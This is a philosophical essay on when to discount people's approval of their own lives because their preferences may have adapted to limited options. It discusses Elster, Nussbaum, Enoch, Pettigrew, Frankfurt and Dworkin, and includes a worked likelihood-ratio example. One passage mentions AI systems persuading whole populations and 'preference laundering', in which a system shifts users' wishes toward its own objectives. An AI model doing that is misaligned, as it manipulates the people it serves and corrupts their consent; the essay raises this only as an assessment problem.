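# When to discount people's approval of their own lives: procedural and substantive tests for adapted preferences

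## What adapted preferences are and why they need a test

An adapted preference is a desire or satisfaction that a person has because it fits the options open to them or the treatment they receive. A worker, for example, may be content with a wage because they have never known a different one. Philosophers and economists, who mostly write "adaptive preference", have argued about the idea since the early 1980s, because many judgments about welfare depend on what people report about their own lives. Governments survey citizens about their satisfaction, and economists infer welfare from choices. Utilitarians judge an arrangement by how much well-being it produces, and many of them measure well-being by how far people get what they want. If people in bad conditions come to want little, all of these measures can be high while the conditions stay bad.

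The usual remedy is to discount a person's report, preference or approval, which means giving it less weight than normal. An assessor who discounts a woman's statement that she is content has to look for other evidence about her life. This doesn't mean concluding that she is miserable. It is hard to know when to discount, because many people in unusual conditions who say they are content are right.

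### The fox and the grapes

The modern discussion of adapted preferences starts from a fable in which a hungry fox finds that he cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour and that he does not want them. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants*, used the fable to criticize utilitarianism. Judged by his present wants, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he believes he cannot have them, so his indifference is a poor argument for keeping them from him.

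Wanting many things one cannot get is hard to live with. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster suggests that the strain often goes away through a causal process "behind my back". Something like a drive pulls the want into line with what is available, without the person choosing or noticing the change. He contrasts this with deliberate character planning. A Stoic or a Buddhist sees that he is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to want less. He acts on a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have.

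Both processes can end in contentment, but Elster expects slightly different results. Character planners tend to raise their opinion of what they can have, while people who adapt tend to run down what they cannot have and often end up wanting even less than they could get. For example, a man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him, or he can cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. These are only tendencies, and Elster concedes that one generally has to examine how the want formed.

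Elster also distinguishes adaptation from similar phenomena. A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned something, in which case moving back will not by itself undo the new taste. If the taste flips with every move, it looks like adaptation. Wishful thinking distorts how a person sees a situation, whereas adaptation changes how they value it. The fox in the fable is therefore a slightly awkward example of adaptation, since he is wrong about the grapes themselves. Elster also excludes the deliberate manipulation of one person's wants by another. He condemns manipulation because it violates autonomy, roughly a person's government of their own life, but he doubts that rulers can do much of it on purpose. Following the historian Paul Veyne, he argues that rulers induce convenient beliefs and values in their subjects only when they are not trying to.

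There is one formal check in the essay. Suppose a person first faces a set of options S₁ and later a different set S₂, and each time ranks all the alternatives, including the ones out of reach. Write x P₁ y for "strictly prefers x to y while facing S₁", and x P₂ y for the same while facing S₂. Elster's tentative condition for autonomous preferences is that there should be no pair x and y for which

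x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Under Elster's condition, a change in the available options may turn a strict preference into indifference, or indifference into a strict preference, but it should not reverse a strict preference. Elster imagines a free civilian who ranks freedom first, life as a concentration camp prisoner second and life as a camp guard last. Inside the camp, where he can only be a prisoner or a guard, he comes to rank guard first, free civilian second and prisoner last. This violates the condition twice, because he used to prefer both freedom and imprisonment to being a guard. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would count it as Stoic self-mastery.

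The check alone is of limited use to an assessor. Elster admitted that he could list many non-autonomous ways of acquiring a want but had no general criterion for an autonomous want. His condition also requires two rankings, each made under a different set of options, and someone who has lived under the same set all her life can supply only one ranking.

### Lifelong habituation

Many of the people who matter most in this debate never gave up a desire for something better, because they never formed one. In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum follows the economist Amartya Sen in treating this lifelong habituation as adaptation too, and she builds her argument on women she met in India.

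Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot in depending on a husband. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself while hers supported the children. She protested about neither, because she saw no prospect of change and did not waste energy on being upset. Nussbaum also talked with women who had been severely malnourished, in a desert village outside Mahabubnagar, Andhra Pradesh, that had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unsanitary. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health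 visitor from the local government.

These three cases differ somewhat. Vasanti wanted the violence to stop but, by Nussbaum's account, lacked the idea that she had a right not to suffer it. Jayamma did not think the division of labour was bad. The Mahabubnagar women did not know plain facts about their health. Karavolas (2017), in the honours thesis *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy*, doubts that Vasanti's case shows a preference at all, because she did not prefer the abuse but was mistaken about her situation. Nussbaum herself hedges on the word "preference". The doubt seems fair and is a good reason to let the term cover satisfaction and acceptance as well as desire.

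Nussbaum reports that the Mahabubnagar women are happy with the improvements and would not choose to go back. Their change of mind resembles learning in Elster's sense, a change that lasts. But this does not by itself show that their earlier contentment was defective, because a government programme had set out to change their minds, and Nussbaum acknowledges that critics accuse feminists who do this of brainwashing. Other people's influence helped cause both the old contentment and the new discontent. An assessor who discounted every attitude with such a cause would have to discount both, and would have no attitudes left to judge by.

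Nussbaum's discussion also covers more deliberate influence than Elster's does. She includes John Stuart Mill's argument in *The Subjection of Women* that men wanted women to obey willingly and used the whole of education to make them do so. Nussbaum counts the resulting submissiveness as an adaptive preference, even though men produced it deliberately.

### Why adaptation alone does not justify discounting

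Everyone fits their wants to their options to some degree. Nobody has unlimited options, as Karavolas points out, and no two people have the same ones. A good deal of this fitting is sensible. Children who want to fly like birds drop the wish and are probably better off. Nussbaum wanted as a child to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to be basketball stars; most of them come to aim at what they can do. These people are much like the fox in the fable of the sour grapes. They wanted something, found it out of reach, and concluded that such a life was not for them. Elster opens the chapter *Sour grapes* in his 1983 book with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which ends by asking whether the fox did not do better than to complain.

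Elster argues that if a person wants to do something, and knows that she is free to do it and free not to, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. The former opera hopeful cannot meet this condition, because she was never free to be a great singer, yet hardly anyone would discount her satisfaction with the career she has.

Forming unconsciously is not enough to make a preference suspect, as Ben Colburn (2011) shows in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, because most preferences form that way. People do not deliberately cultivate hunger before dinner or a wish for sleep at bedtime, and a standard that cast doubt on eating and sleeping would be strange. Calling adaptation "causal" does not distinguish it from character planning, which has causes too. Colburn still thinks the problem lies in the process, in influences of which the person is necessarily unaware. Nussbaum instead focuses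 on what the person has stopped wanting or never wanted. In her view, this is what separates Jayamma from the disappointed basketball player, since people have a right to fair treatment at work but not to basketball stardom. To draw that distinction, an assessor needs an account of what people are entitled to, which the fable does not contain.

### Procedural and substantive tests

The main division in the subject is between procedural and substantive tests, and Colburn and Nussbaum here fall on opposite sides of it. An assessor using a procedural test examines how a person holds a desire or came to hold it, and ignores what the desire is for. She might find out whether the person approves of the desire on reflection, or would disown it on learning where it came from. With a substantive test, she applies a standard of what is good for people or considers evidence of their actual condition,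 such as whether they have enough to eat or could leave if they wanted to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* similarly distinguishes procedural from substantive theories of autonomy, and divides the substantive ones into strong and weak. Strong theories restrict what an autonomous person can want, so a preference for slavery or subservience cannot be autonomous, however it was formed. Weak theories don't directly limit what a person can want, but they require her to meet some value-laden condition, such as having self-respect or a sense of her own worth.

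Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how procedural and substantive tests differ. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and counts her own interests as less important than his. If she identifies wholeheartedly with this way of living, she passes at least one well-known procedural test. She fails a strong substantive test because of what she wants. She fails a weak substantive test because she ranks her own interests below her husband's, but a woman who did the same things with her self-respect intact could pass it.

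Procedural tests appeal to people who do not want to impose one view of the good life on everybody, but upbringing can shape the standards a person uses to judge her desires as well as the desires themselves. Substantive tests avoid that problem, but somebody has to choose the standard and defend it to people who disagree.

Nussbaum doubts that a purely procedural test exists. Her best example is the test proposed by the philosopher Richard Brandt, who called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which is repeated reflection on the available facts with no appeal to authority, reward or evaluative language. Brandt thought that this would weaken the exaggerated desires that early deprivation produces. He cited a wealthy man who had grown up fatherless in the Depression and still wore second-hand clothes and ate stale bread to save for his old age. Nussbaum replies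 that nobody can call this man's desire exaggerated without a view about how much concern for money is proper, and Brandt had promised to do without such views. She concludes that any acceptable procedure will contain so many values that it becomes a substantive test. That may go too far, because a rule that people must reflect free from intimidation involves a value judgment about how they should form their desires but still leaves open what they should want.

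### Two ways to get it wrong

A wrongful discount occurs when an assessor dismisses approval that deserved full weight, and a missed adaptation occurs when the assessor accepts approval they should have discounted.

Nussbaum points out that if we never discount people's approval of their own lives, Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay becomes a reason to leave it unequal, and the women of Mahabubnagar do not need clean water because they have not asked for it. Elster imagines that industrialisation raises people's wants faster than their means, so that they are less satisfied than before but would not go back. A utilitarian who compares total satisfaction before and after has to recommend the old life. Elster finds that recommendation unacceptable and compares it to solving social problems with vast doses of tranquillisers.

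Terlazzo (2014), however, warns in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that a theory that improperly discounts a person's preferences risks discounting her as a moral agent too. On her view, even a state that leaves people free to live as they like may fail to respect them if it refuses to recognise their preferences as valuable.

Guarding against one error tends to produce more of the other. Elster observes that people adapt more easily when they have few options. Suppose an assessor uses only this test: she discounts a person's contentment if the person has fewer than a set number of real alternatives. If she sets the number high, she discounts Jayamma's acceptance of her wage, but also the contentment of the Sufi Pirzadi women whom the philosopher Uma Narayan describes, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. These women acknowledge that seclusion severely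 limits their education and mobility, but they also value the propriety and standing it brings them. The assessor wrongly discounts the contentment of any of them who would choose this life from a much longer list of options. If she lowers the number, she gives full weight to the contentment of more of the Pirzadi women, but eventually also to Jayamma's acceptance of her wage. Some people with few options would have chosen the same life anyway, and some with more options have still adapted, so no number reliably separates adapted preferences from the rest.

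Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, which is why assessors should look beyond the number of options. A badly chosen test can also cause both. An assessor who tested for the fox's pattern, in which a desire is held and then given up, would wrongly discount the contentment of an adult who used to dream of singing opera. She would also wrongly accept the contentment of Jayamma, who, as far as Nussbaum reports, had never expected equal pay.

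The hardest case for all these tests is a civilization whose members approve of it because AI systems persuaded them to. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems already help shape what people value and want, and *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system gradually shifts users' wishes towards its own objectives. Almost everyone in that civilization might sincerely report that life there is good, and an assessor would have to decide how much weight to give those reports.

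## Decide what is being discounted and for what purpose

An assessor can discount a woman's approval of her life in three ways. The assessor may treat the approval as weak evidence of how the woman is faring, or may give her preference less weight in policy, for instance when a government decides who gets healthcare first. The assessor may also deny that her choice or consent has authority, meaning the power to settle what other people may do to her and what they must let her do. A reason that justifies one of these often doesn't justify another.

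Richard Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, divides the subject similarly. He asks whether satisfying an adapted preference makes a person better off, whether the preference should count in a group decision based on members' preferences, and whether it protects the person from interference. The first question is about what well-being consists of, whereas an assessor often just wants to know how much a person's report reveals about it.

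A hospital case shows that two of the three acts can be justified when the third is not. Symons and Pennings (2022), in *Respect for autonomy in medical ethics*, mention patients who turn down treatment that would extend their lives but leave them disabled, because they have absorbed their society's prejudices against disabled people. Suppose a surgeon offers such a man an amputation that would save his life, and he refuses because he has always heard that a life like that is not worth living. His refusal is poor evidence of how he would fare afterwards, since he has never lived with a disability. A health ministry deciding whether to fund amputations and rehabilitation should also give his preference little weight. But if he is competent and understands that he will die without the amputation, the surgeon still must not operate.

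It may also be right to discount a person's consent to something that would be good for her. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), an essay for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Pettigrew imagines a patient whose family threatens to cut her off unless she signs a consent form. A surgeon who knows about the threat does wrong by operating, and this seems true even if the operation would be very good for the patient.

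Whether a preference is good evidence of someone's interests is also a separate question from whether it should guide policy. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, calls a preference "well-being adaptive" if the person formed it irrationally and it is a poor guide to her interests, and "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. After the Bengal famine of the 1940s, some widows may have gone short of food because they cared more about their children's health than their own, or because they expected the children to look after them later. Begon argues that such a preference could be rational and a good guide to what was best for a widow in a terrible situation. It would still be a bad reason to give her lower priority for healthcare. The fox in the fable is the reverse case, because he would be better off if he wanted the grapes and could reach them,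 but he isn't entitled to them.

Even within policy, how much a person's contentment matters depends on why she has a claim to help. *What Do 'Humans' Need?* argues that contentment can weaken a claim based on how she feels, but she may have other claims that rest on something else. For example, if two women lack clean water and one is content while the other is miserable, the contented woman has a weaker claim to help with her mood but an equal claim to a well.

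### Find out what the person prefers it to

Before discounting a preference, an assessor also needs to know what the person is comparing. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent for composing and takes up philosophy. Her preference for philosophy over law has not changed, so it is not adapted. She has adapted only if she now prefers philosophy to composing and would do so even if she could compose.

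The same question complicates John Stuart Mill's example of women who enter polygamous marriages in a Mormon community. If a woman prefers being a third wife to staying unmarried in that community, she may be choosing the best of several bad options. If she would also prefer it to life in a more equal society that was open to her, adaptation becomes a more plausible explanation. Enoch points out that taking away her best option, without changing whatever made the others worse, would wrong her further.

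Symons and Pennings offer Charlotte Lucas, who marries the loathsome Mr Collins in *Pride and Prejudice*, as an example of someone with an adapted preference. She is a doubtful example by Enoch's standard. They say she marries out of pragmatism, because single women had little chance of financial security. Nothing in that account suggests she would turn down a better man or an income of her own.

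People can also be satisfied with a condition they would prefer not to have. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton on people with permanent colostomies, who report more well-being than they had expected but would still prefer to live without one. They therefore have no preference for life with a colostomy that an assessor could discount.

### Dorsey's red herring

All of this assumes that adaptation is worth looking for, but Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, thinks philosophers pay it far too much attention. Theories of morality, personal good and political justice often give people's preferences a large role. Adapted preferences look like exceptions, so many philosophers have taken them as a reason to revise the theories. Dorsey does not say whether the usual examples are problematic, but he argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive.

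Jayamma accepted her lower pay at the brick kiln with no prospect of anything else. Imagine a second worker who could get equal pay down the road but stays at the kiln because a bad book convinced her that women deserve less. Her acceptance is not an adaptation to her options. But if it is a mistake to treat Jayamma's acceptance as making the wage fair, it is the same mistake with the second worker, and a theory of fair pay explains both. The would-be opera singer did adapt, but harmlessly. On this view, adaptation gives us no special reason to revise a theory of value, because the theory should already cover whatever is wrong in the bad cases, such as unfairness or ignorance.

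The best reply is to look for a fault in the adapting itself. Eftekhari (2020), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, argues that some adapted preferences involve a peculiar error in reasoning. Suppose a man choosing between two cars prefers the more fuel-efficient one because his long commute makes efficiency matter more to him than an elegant interior. Then he learns that he can't get it. He may sensibly buy the other car. But if he now decides that fuel efficiency matters less than he thought, he has made a mistake, because his commute was his only reason for the ranking and it hasn't changed. In the more typical version of the error, the person changes their description of the option, as the fox does when he decides that the grapes are sour, even though being out of reach is no evidence that they are.

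Enoch argues that if longing for a career in music makes the teenager unhappy, she has a reason to get rid of the longing, but she has not learned anything about whether music is a worse career. He compares her to someone paid to believe that the number of stars is even. The money is a reason to have the belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. But he adds that adapting may still be the best thing to do, especially for someone who has to survive under oppression, and that this kind of irrationality does not make a preference any less the person's own.

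The reply shows that adapting can itself be a fault, but it probably doesn't defend much of what Dorsey attacks. He could answer that the fault is bad reasoning, which bribes and flattery also produce. The reply also applies to people who once ranked the better option higher and then talked themselves out of it, which Jayamma never did, as far as Nussbaum reports. Dorsey therefore seems mostly right about theories of value. Adaptation can still matter a great deal as evidence, because it changes how often people in bad conditions say they are content.

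### Whether unjustly shaped preferences keep their authority

Doctors face the question of authority when they decide whose requests and refusals to act on. Symons and Pennings (2024), in *First among equals?*, consider preferences that are based on social injustice and may perpetuate it. Some philosophers hold that these preferences have no authority because they reflect the patient's society rather than her true self. If so, a doctor who declines to act on one does not violate the patient's autonomy. Symons and Pennings reply that it is very difficult to draw a principled line between such preferences and ordinary ones, especially one that clinicians could use with real patients. They therefore doubt that anyone can simply call these preferences non-autonomous. But in their 2022 summary, they urge caution about satisfying them all and suggest that autonomy should never totally override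 the other principles of medical ethics.

A difference can be real even if the line is hard to draw, but a doctor who has to decide soon needs a line. Enoch proposes that a preference is less autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way, even if she endorses it. If Aesop had stolen grapes that the fox was entitled to and could easily reach, and the fox had then stopped wanting them, his new preference would be less than fully autonomous. How much less depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played. The phrase "in the appropriate way" excludes cases such as a kidnap victim who finds a piano in the room where he is held and comes to love playing it. Enoch admits that he cannot define the phrase precisely.

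Pettigrew's 2024 paper raises two objections to Enoch's account. The first is a counterexample in which a gay man in a severely homophobic society prefers to solve his problems alone. He finds that he cannot end his own oppression that way, grudgingly joins an activist group, and eventually comes to value collective work for its own sake. Oppression directly shaped his new preference, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call it non-autonomous. The second objection is that Enoch's account threatens to be circular. A society might steer women towards caring roles and men towards self-interested ones, and give each group moderate preferences that its roles then satisfy. Whether that society is oppressive depends partly on whether the preferences are adapted in the bad way, but on Enoch's account that depends on whether the society is oppressive.

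In the 2026 essay, Pettigrew looks for the difference in how the pressure works. Holt never wanted children, but has one under unjust pressure from a partner and society. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenting, and games that once seemed dull become a way of bonding. Pettigrew thinks that Holt's consent to a second child would be fully effective, because Holt came to the new preference by paying attention to parenting itself. He contrasts this with a patient who agrees to a risky operation because everything around her, from films to school lessons, has taught her that only productive lives have value. She had room to make up her own mind but no access to other ways of thinking, so her consent is less than fully effective.

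This works for the activist but is harder for the surgeon to apply, because consent can be partly effective but a surgeon can't partly operate. The patient who agrees to the risky operation and the man who refuses the amputation may also have learned the same prejudice. If it weakens her consent, the surgeon has less permission to operate on her. If it weakens the man's refusal, it doesn't follow that the surgeon may operate on him, as long as he is competent to decide. Enoch distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the last word, which he calls sovereignty. Injustice may have made this man less able to live by his own deep commitments, but he still has the last word on whether his leg is amputated.

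### How much approval tells an assessor

When the question is only about evidence, simple arithmetic shows how far to discount. The assessor starts with the odds that a person's life is good, given everything she knows apart from the person's approval. These are the prior odds. The odds after hearing the approval are the posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(approval if life is good) / P(approval if life is bad)

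The fraction is the likelihood ratio. P(approval if life is bad) is the probability that a person whose life is bad approves of it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of people with good lives approve of them and 30% of people with bad lives do. The ratio is 90/30 = 3, so hearing that someone approves triples the odds that her life is good. If people in bad conditions adapt so thoroughly that 80% of them approve, the ratio falls to 90/80 = 1.125, and approval raises the odds by only 12.5%. The table starts from even odds, a 50% chance that the life is good, and also shows the effect of hearing that someone does not approve.

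| Invented case | Approve if life is good | Approve if life is bad | Chance life is good after approval | Chance life is good after disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little adaptation | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Heavy adaptation | 90% | 80% | about 53% | about 33% |

When adaptation is heavy, approval barely changes an assessor's estimate of whether a life is good. Approval would count against a life only if people with bad lives approved more often than people with good ones. That could happen in a country where the police punish complaints and only the well-connected dare to make them. Adaptation alone brings the two approval rates closer together, which makes approval less informative but does not show that a life is bad.

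Disapproval is still fairly informative in the second row, where it halves the odds, while approval raises them by only an eighth. An assessor with good grounds for discounting a village's contentment should therefore still listen carefully to the few people who complain.

She should also be careful about adding up approvals. If twenty villagers approved independently, a ratio of 1.125 for each would multiply the odds that village life is good by about ten. But if they all approve because they grew up with the same teaching, or because one AI system persuaded them all, the twentieth report may add almost nothing to the first.

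Anyone who uses the formula to discount approval as evidence has to say what makes a life good other than the person's approval of it. If a good life were simply one that the person approves of, nobody with a bad life would sincerely approve of it, and sincere approval would prove that a life is good.

### The charge of disrespect

Many critics say it is disrespectful to call someone's preferences adapted. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, tries to answer this objection by setting standards for the options a person has rather than for the option she prefers.

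The charge is strongest against denying authority. If officials tell one of Mill's Mormon women that her decision to marry does not count, they take away her final say over her own marriage, and Enoch accepts that this can be an attack on her sovereignty. But he denies that diagnosing her preference as adapted is itself an insult. He places the fault in her situation, or in the people who put her there, and thinks the diagnosis implies nothing about her agency or moral responsibility. That seems right when a philosopher reaches the conclusion privately, but it is less reassuring when a doctor or an official acts on the diagnosis.

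Discounting a preference in policy need not be disrespectful in this way. Begon would exclude some preferences from debates about what everyone is entitled to, because the people who hold them never had the opportunity they reject. This doesn't imply that they reason badly, and Begon cites the philosopher Serene Khader's defence of the widows as rational agents. Zhou (2025), in *Ectogenesis, gestational preferences and the social coercion argument*, makes a similar argument about ectogenesis, the development of a baby entirely outside the body. She argues that injustice may have shaped some women's preference for pregnancy, and that this matters for how societies pursue gender equality, but she denies that the preference is unworthy of respect. Terlazzo's earlier warning still applies to a state that treats such preferences as worthless.

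Treating a report as weak evidence is disrespectful if the assessor has no good reason to distrust it. *Disability, rationality, and justice*, also by Begon, describes pervasive mistrust of already underrepresented groups as a serious epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as sources of knowledge. An assessor using the formula commits this injustice if she assumes, without data, that 80% of disabled people with bad lives would approve of them, because she finds it hard to believe that disabled people could be happy. She needs evidence for that number, just as she would need evidence to discount a colleague's statement that he loves his job.

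## Test whether people endorse their own desires: Frankfurt and Dworkin

An assessor who wonders whether to discount a woman's contentment can ask her whether she approves of being content with a life like hers. If she says she wishes she could get angry about her wage, her contentment deserves less weight than if she approved of it.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this kind of approval in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. Frankfurt was writing about free will and moral responsibility, not poverty or oppression. His account places no limits on what a person may want.

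### First-order and second-order desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as to take a drug or to work. Most people have many first-order desires they never act on. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves a person to act. A second-order desire is a desire about a first-order desire, such as a wish to have it or to be rid of it.

Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and may even make sure that he can't. By contrast, a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to win out over his other desires has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a desire that a particular first-order desire should be his will, or what moves him to act. By forming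 this volition, he identifies with the desire to work and makes it more fully his own.

Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same craving and cannot resist it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he gives in, he can truthfully say that he acted against his will. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. ("Wanton" is Frankfurt's word for any creature without second-order volitions, including animals and very young children.) The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade, he would do what he could to restore it.

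The willing addict would take the drug even if he disapproved of taking it. Frankfurt therefore denies that the addict's will is free, but holds that he takes the drug freely, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on. Unlike Elster, Frankfurt does not ask whether the person was free to act otherwise, so a woman with only one option can pass his test as easily as a woman with twenty.

### Wholeheartedness and resignation

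In his later work, Frankfurt writes more about wholeheartedness. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) describes a wholehearted person as someone whose motive for acting doesn't conflict with any of her higher-order desires. She may still have conflicting lower-order desires. Taylor (2010) explains in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes* that even an unwilling addict can be wholehearted if he rejects his craving completely. An ambivalent person accepts both sides of a conflict as her own, like someone who wants to commit herself to a career and also wants not to.

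Frankfurt also came to require less for identification. In the 2005 lectures he treats it as people's normal relation to their own desires, which they may accept "with a welcoming approval, or in weary resignation". Taylor cites a clarification in which Frankfurt calls this acceptance a neutral attitude that implies nothing about what the person thinks of the desire.

Weary acceptance may be enough for a theory of responsibility, but it is not enough for an assessor, who is often worried about this kind of resignation. If it counts, Jayamma passes the test, since she was resigned to her unequal pay. An assessor deciding how much weight to give someone's approval should therefore require endorsement, meaning that the person approves of the desire when she reflects on it.

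### What an assessor would ask

Suppose a woman says that she is content to stay at home and look after her family. An assessor could ask her four questions.

1. *What do you want to do, and do you also want anything that conflicts with it?* No answer to this question fails. The assessor only needs to know which desires the woman has.
2. *Which of these desires do you want to act on?* She passes if she names the desire that she acts on now. If she says that she wants to go out to work but can't bring herself to, she is in the position of the unwilling addict.
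3. *If your wish to stay at home began to fade, would you try to keep it?* Frankfurt observes that people who care about something want to go on wanting it, whereas someone with an idle urge to flick away a crumb would not mind losing the urge. A woman who would be relieved to lose the wish does not endorse it.
4. *Why?*

A woman who says she has never thought about whether she endorses a desire has neither passed nor failed the test, and the assessor should give her time. The assessor also shouldn't require perfect harmony among a person's desires. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, points out that Frankfurt's strongest statements about wholeheartedness answer a theoretical problem and do not describe how people normally exercise their autonomy. A nurse who sometimes wishes she had become a vet can still endorse being a nurse, and the assessor would be wrong to discount her approval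 when she says she likes her job.

Frankfurt doesn't require the fourth question. He allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, and he sets no restriction on their reasons. But an assessor needs to know the reasons. Two kiln workers might both want to stay content with their pay, one because she thinks it is fair and the other because she thinks anger would make her ill and change nothing. Both endorse their contentment, but only the first approves of the wage. The second worker's reason has no bearing on whether the pay is fair, just as being paid to hold a belief about the stars, in Enoch's example, has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The assessor can respect her decision to stay calm without treating it as support for the wage.

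### The regress

If a first-order desire needs the backing of a second-order desire, it is hard to see why the second-order desire doesn't need backing too. Watson raised this objection in his 1975 essay *Free Agency*. He argued that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. A person might also be a wanton about her second-order desires and not care which of them prevails.

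Frankfurt anticipated this problem in 1971, replying that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this arbitrary because it amounted to refusing to consider any higher levels. According to Peeters in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that the idea had been "terribly obscure".

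By 1987, as Taylor recounts, Frankfurt held that a person can stop enquiring once she has decided without reservation, believing that no further accurate enquiry would change her mind. Someone checking a sum can likewise reasonably stop once she is confident that she would keep getting the same answer. This gives her a reason to stop, which the earlier reply did not. But people can also make decisions that they later disown. The philosopher David Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement, loses his temper, and parts from him in anger. The man realises only afterwards that his accumulated grievances had hardened into a decision to end the friendship. Velleman thinks that the decision came from the man's resentment and was not truly his own.

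In 1992 Frankfurt gave his third answer, satisfaction. A person identifies with a desire if she has a higher-order desire in favour of it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire, meaning she has no interest in changing it. Since satisfaction is the absence of an interest, it doesn't need a further desire to support it, and the regress stops. Frankfurt adds that her lack of interest must come from her understanding of how things are with her. Taylor doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish this kind of satisfaction from simply not caring.

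Satisfaction probably does stop the regress, but it makes the test worse at finding adapted preferences, because thorough adaptation removes people's interest in making changes. The only remaining safeguard is the requirement that a person understand her situation. To check that, an assessor has to find out what she knows about other ways of living, and can't learn this from how her desires are arranged.

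Watson prefers to look at people's values, the principles and aims they would defend in a cool and honest moment as part of a good life. His example is a woman who was brought up to think divorce is always wrong and still recoils from it, although she no longer sees any justification for staying married. An assessor can find such a conflict by asking her what she thinks is worth doing, which is an easier question than which desires she wants to have. But her upbringing may have shaped her values too, and Watson admits that worries about where attitudes come from apply to his own theory.

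### When reflection sides with the adaptation

Frankfurt's test favours the higher-order desire, which may be the adapted one. A woman might resent her husband's orders but wish she were the sort of wife who didn't. In Frankfurt's scheme, her resentment has the same standing as the unwilling addict's craving, because she wants to be free of it. But she may have learned that wish from sermons, while her resentment grew out of her experience of the marriage. An assessor who always sided with the higher-order desire would discount her resentment, the more informative of the two.

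In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, the philosopher John Christman discusses a similar case from Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*. Jude is in love with his cousin Sue but still married to his estranged wife. He breaks into cold sweats at the thought of Sue leaving, but when he reflects on his feelings, he tells himself they are only a friend's concern for a relative. Christman uses the case to show that a person's emotions can reveal more about him than his reflections do. An assessor who discovers such a conflict has good reason not to take a report of contentment at face value, but she still has to work out whether to believe the person's emotions or his reflections.

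### Implanted approval

Other people can also produce a person's higher-order desires. Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from infancy to like their place in society, might have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. Taylor gives the example of Brian, whom a cult abducted several years ago. The cult's leader has worked to change his desires ever since. Brian no longer wants to leave, and he writes a new will that gives everything to the leader. He identifies fully with what he is doing, so he passes the test.

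Frankfurt accepts this result. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he supposes that someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. Both may then be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick different switches for the same light may both be fully responsible for turning it on. In a later reply, which Taylor quotes, he says that even if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, that person would be responsible for the choices that followed from it. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and Frankfurt thinks it makes no difference whether they are natural forces or another person's plans. In the 2005 lectures, he writes that what counts is how we manage ourselves now, "and not the story of how we came to be" in our present situation.

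Taylor complains that Frankfurt denies a widely shared intuition without explaining it away. The complaint is fair, but Frankfurt has a point, because parents also have plans for their children's characters, and it is hard to say why a cult leader's plans differ in kind.

But an assessor doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it is about responsibility. Even if Frankfurt is right that Brian is fully responsible for his new will however he came to have it, how he came to approve of the cult makes his approval poor evidence that the cult is good for him. The leader set out to make him approve and would have done so however badly the cult treated him. People with bad lives in this cult are therefore about as likely to approve as people with good ones, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

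### Dworkin's repair

In the 1970s, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin developed a theory of autonomy with two conditions. Authenticity requires that the person, on reflection, approve of the desires she acts on. Procedural independence requires that this approval not come from influences that undermine her ability to reflect, such as hypnosis or manipulation. Brian meets the first condition but not the second. By the time of *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin put less weight on approval and more on a person's capacity to reflect on her desires and try to change them.

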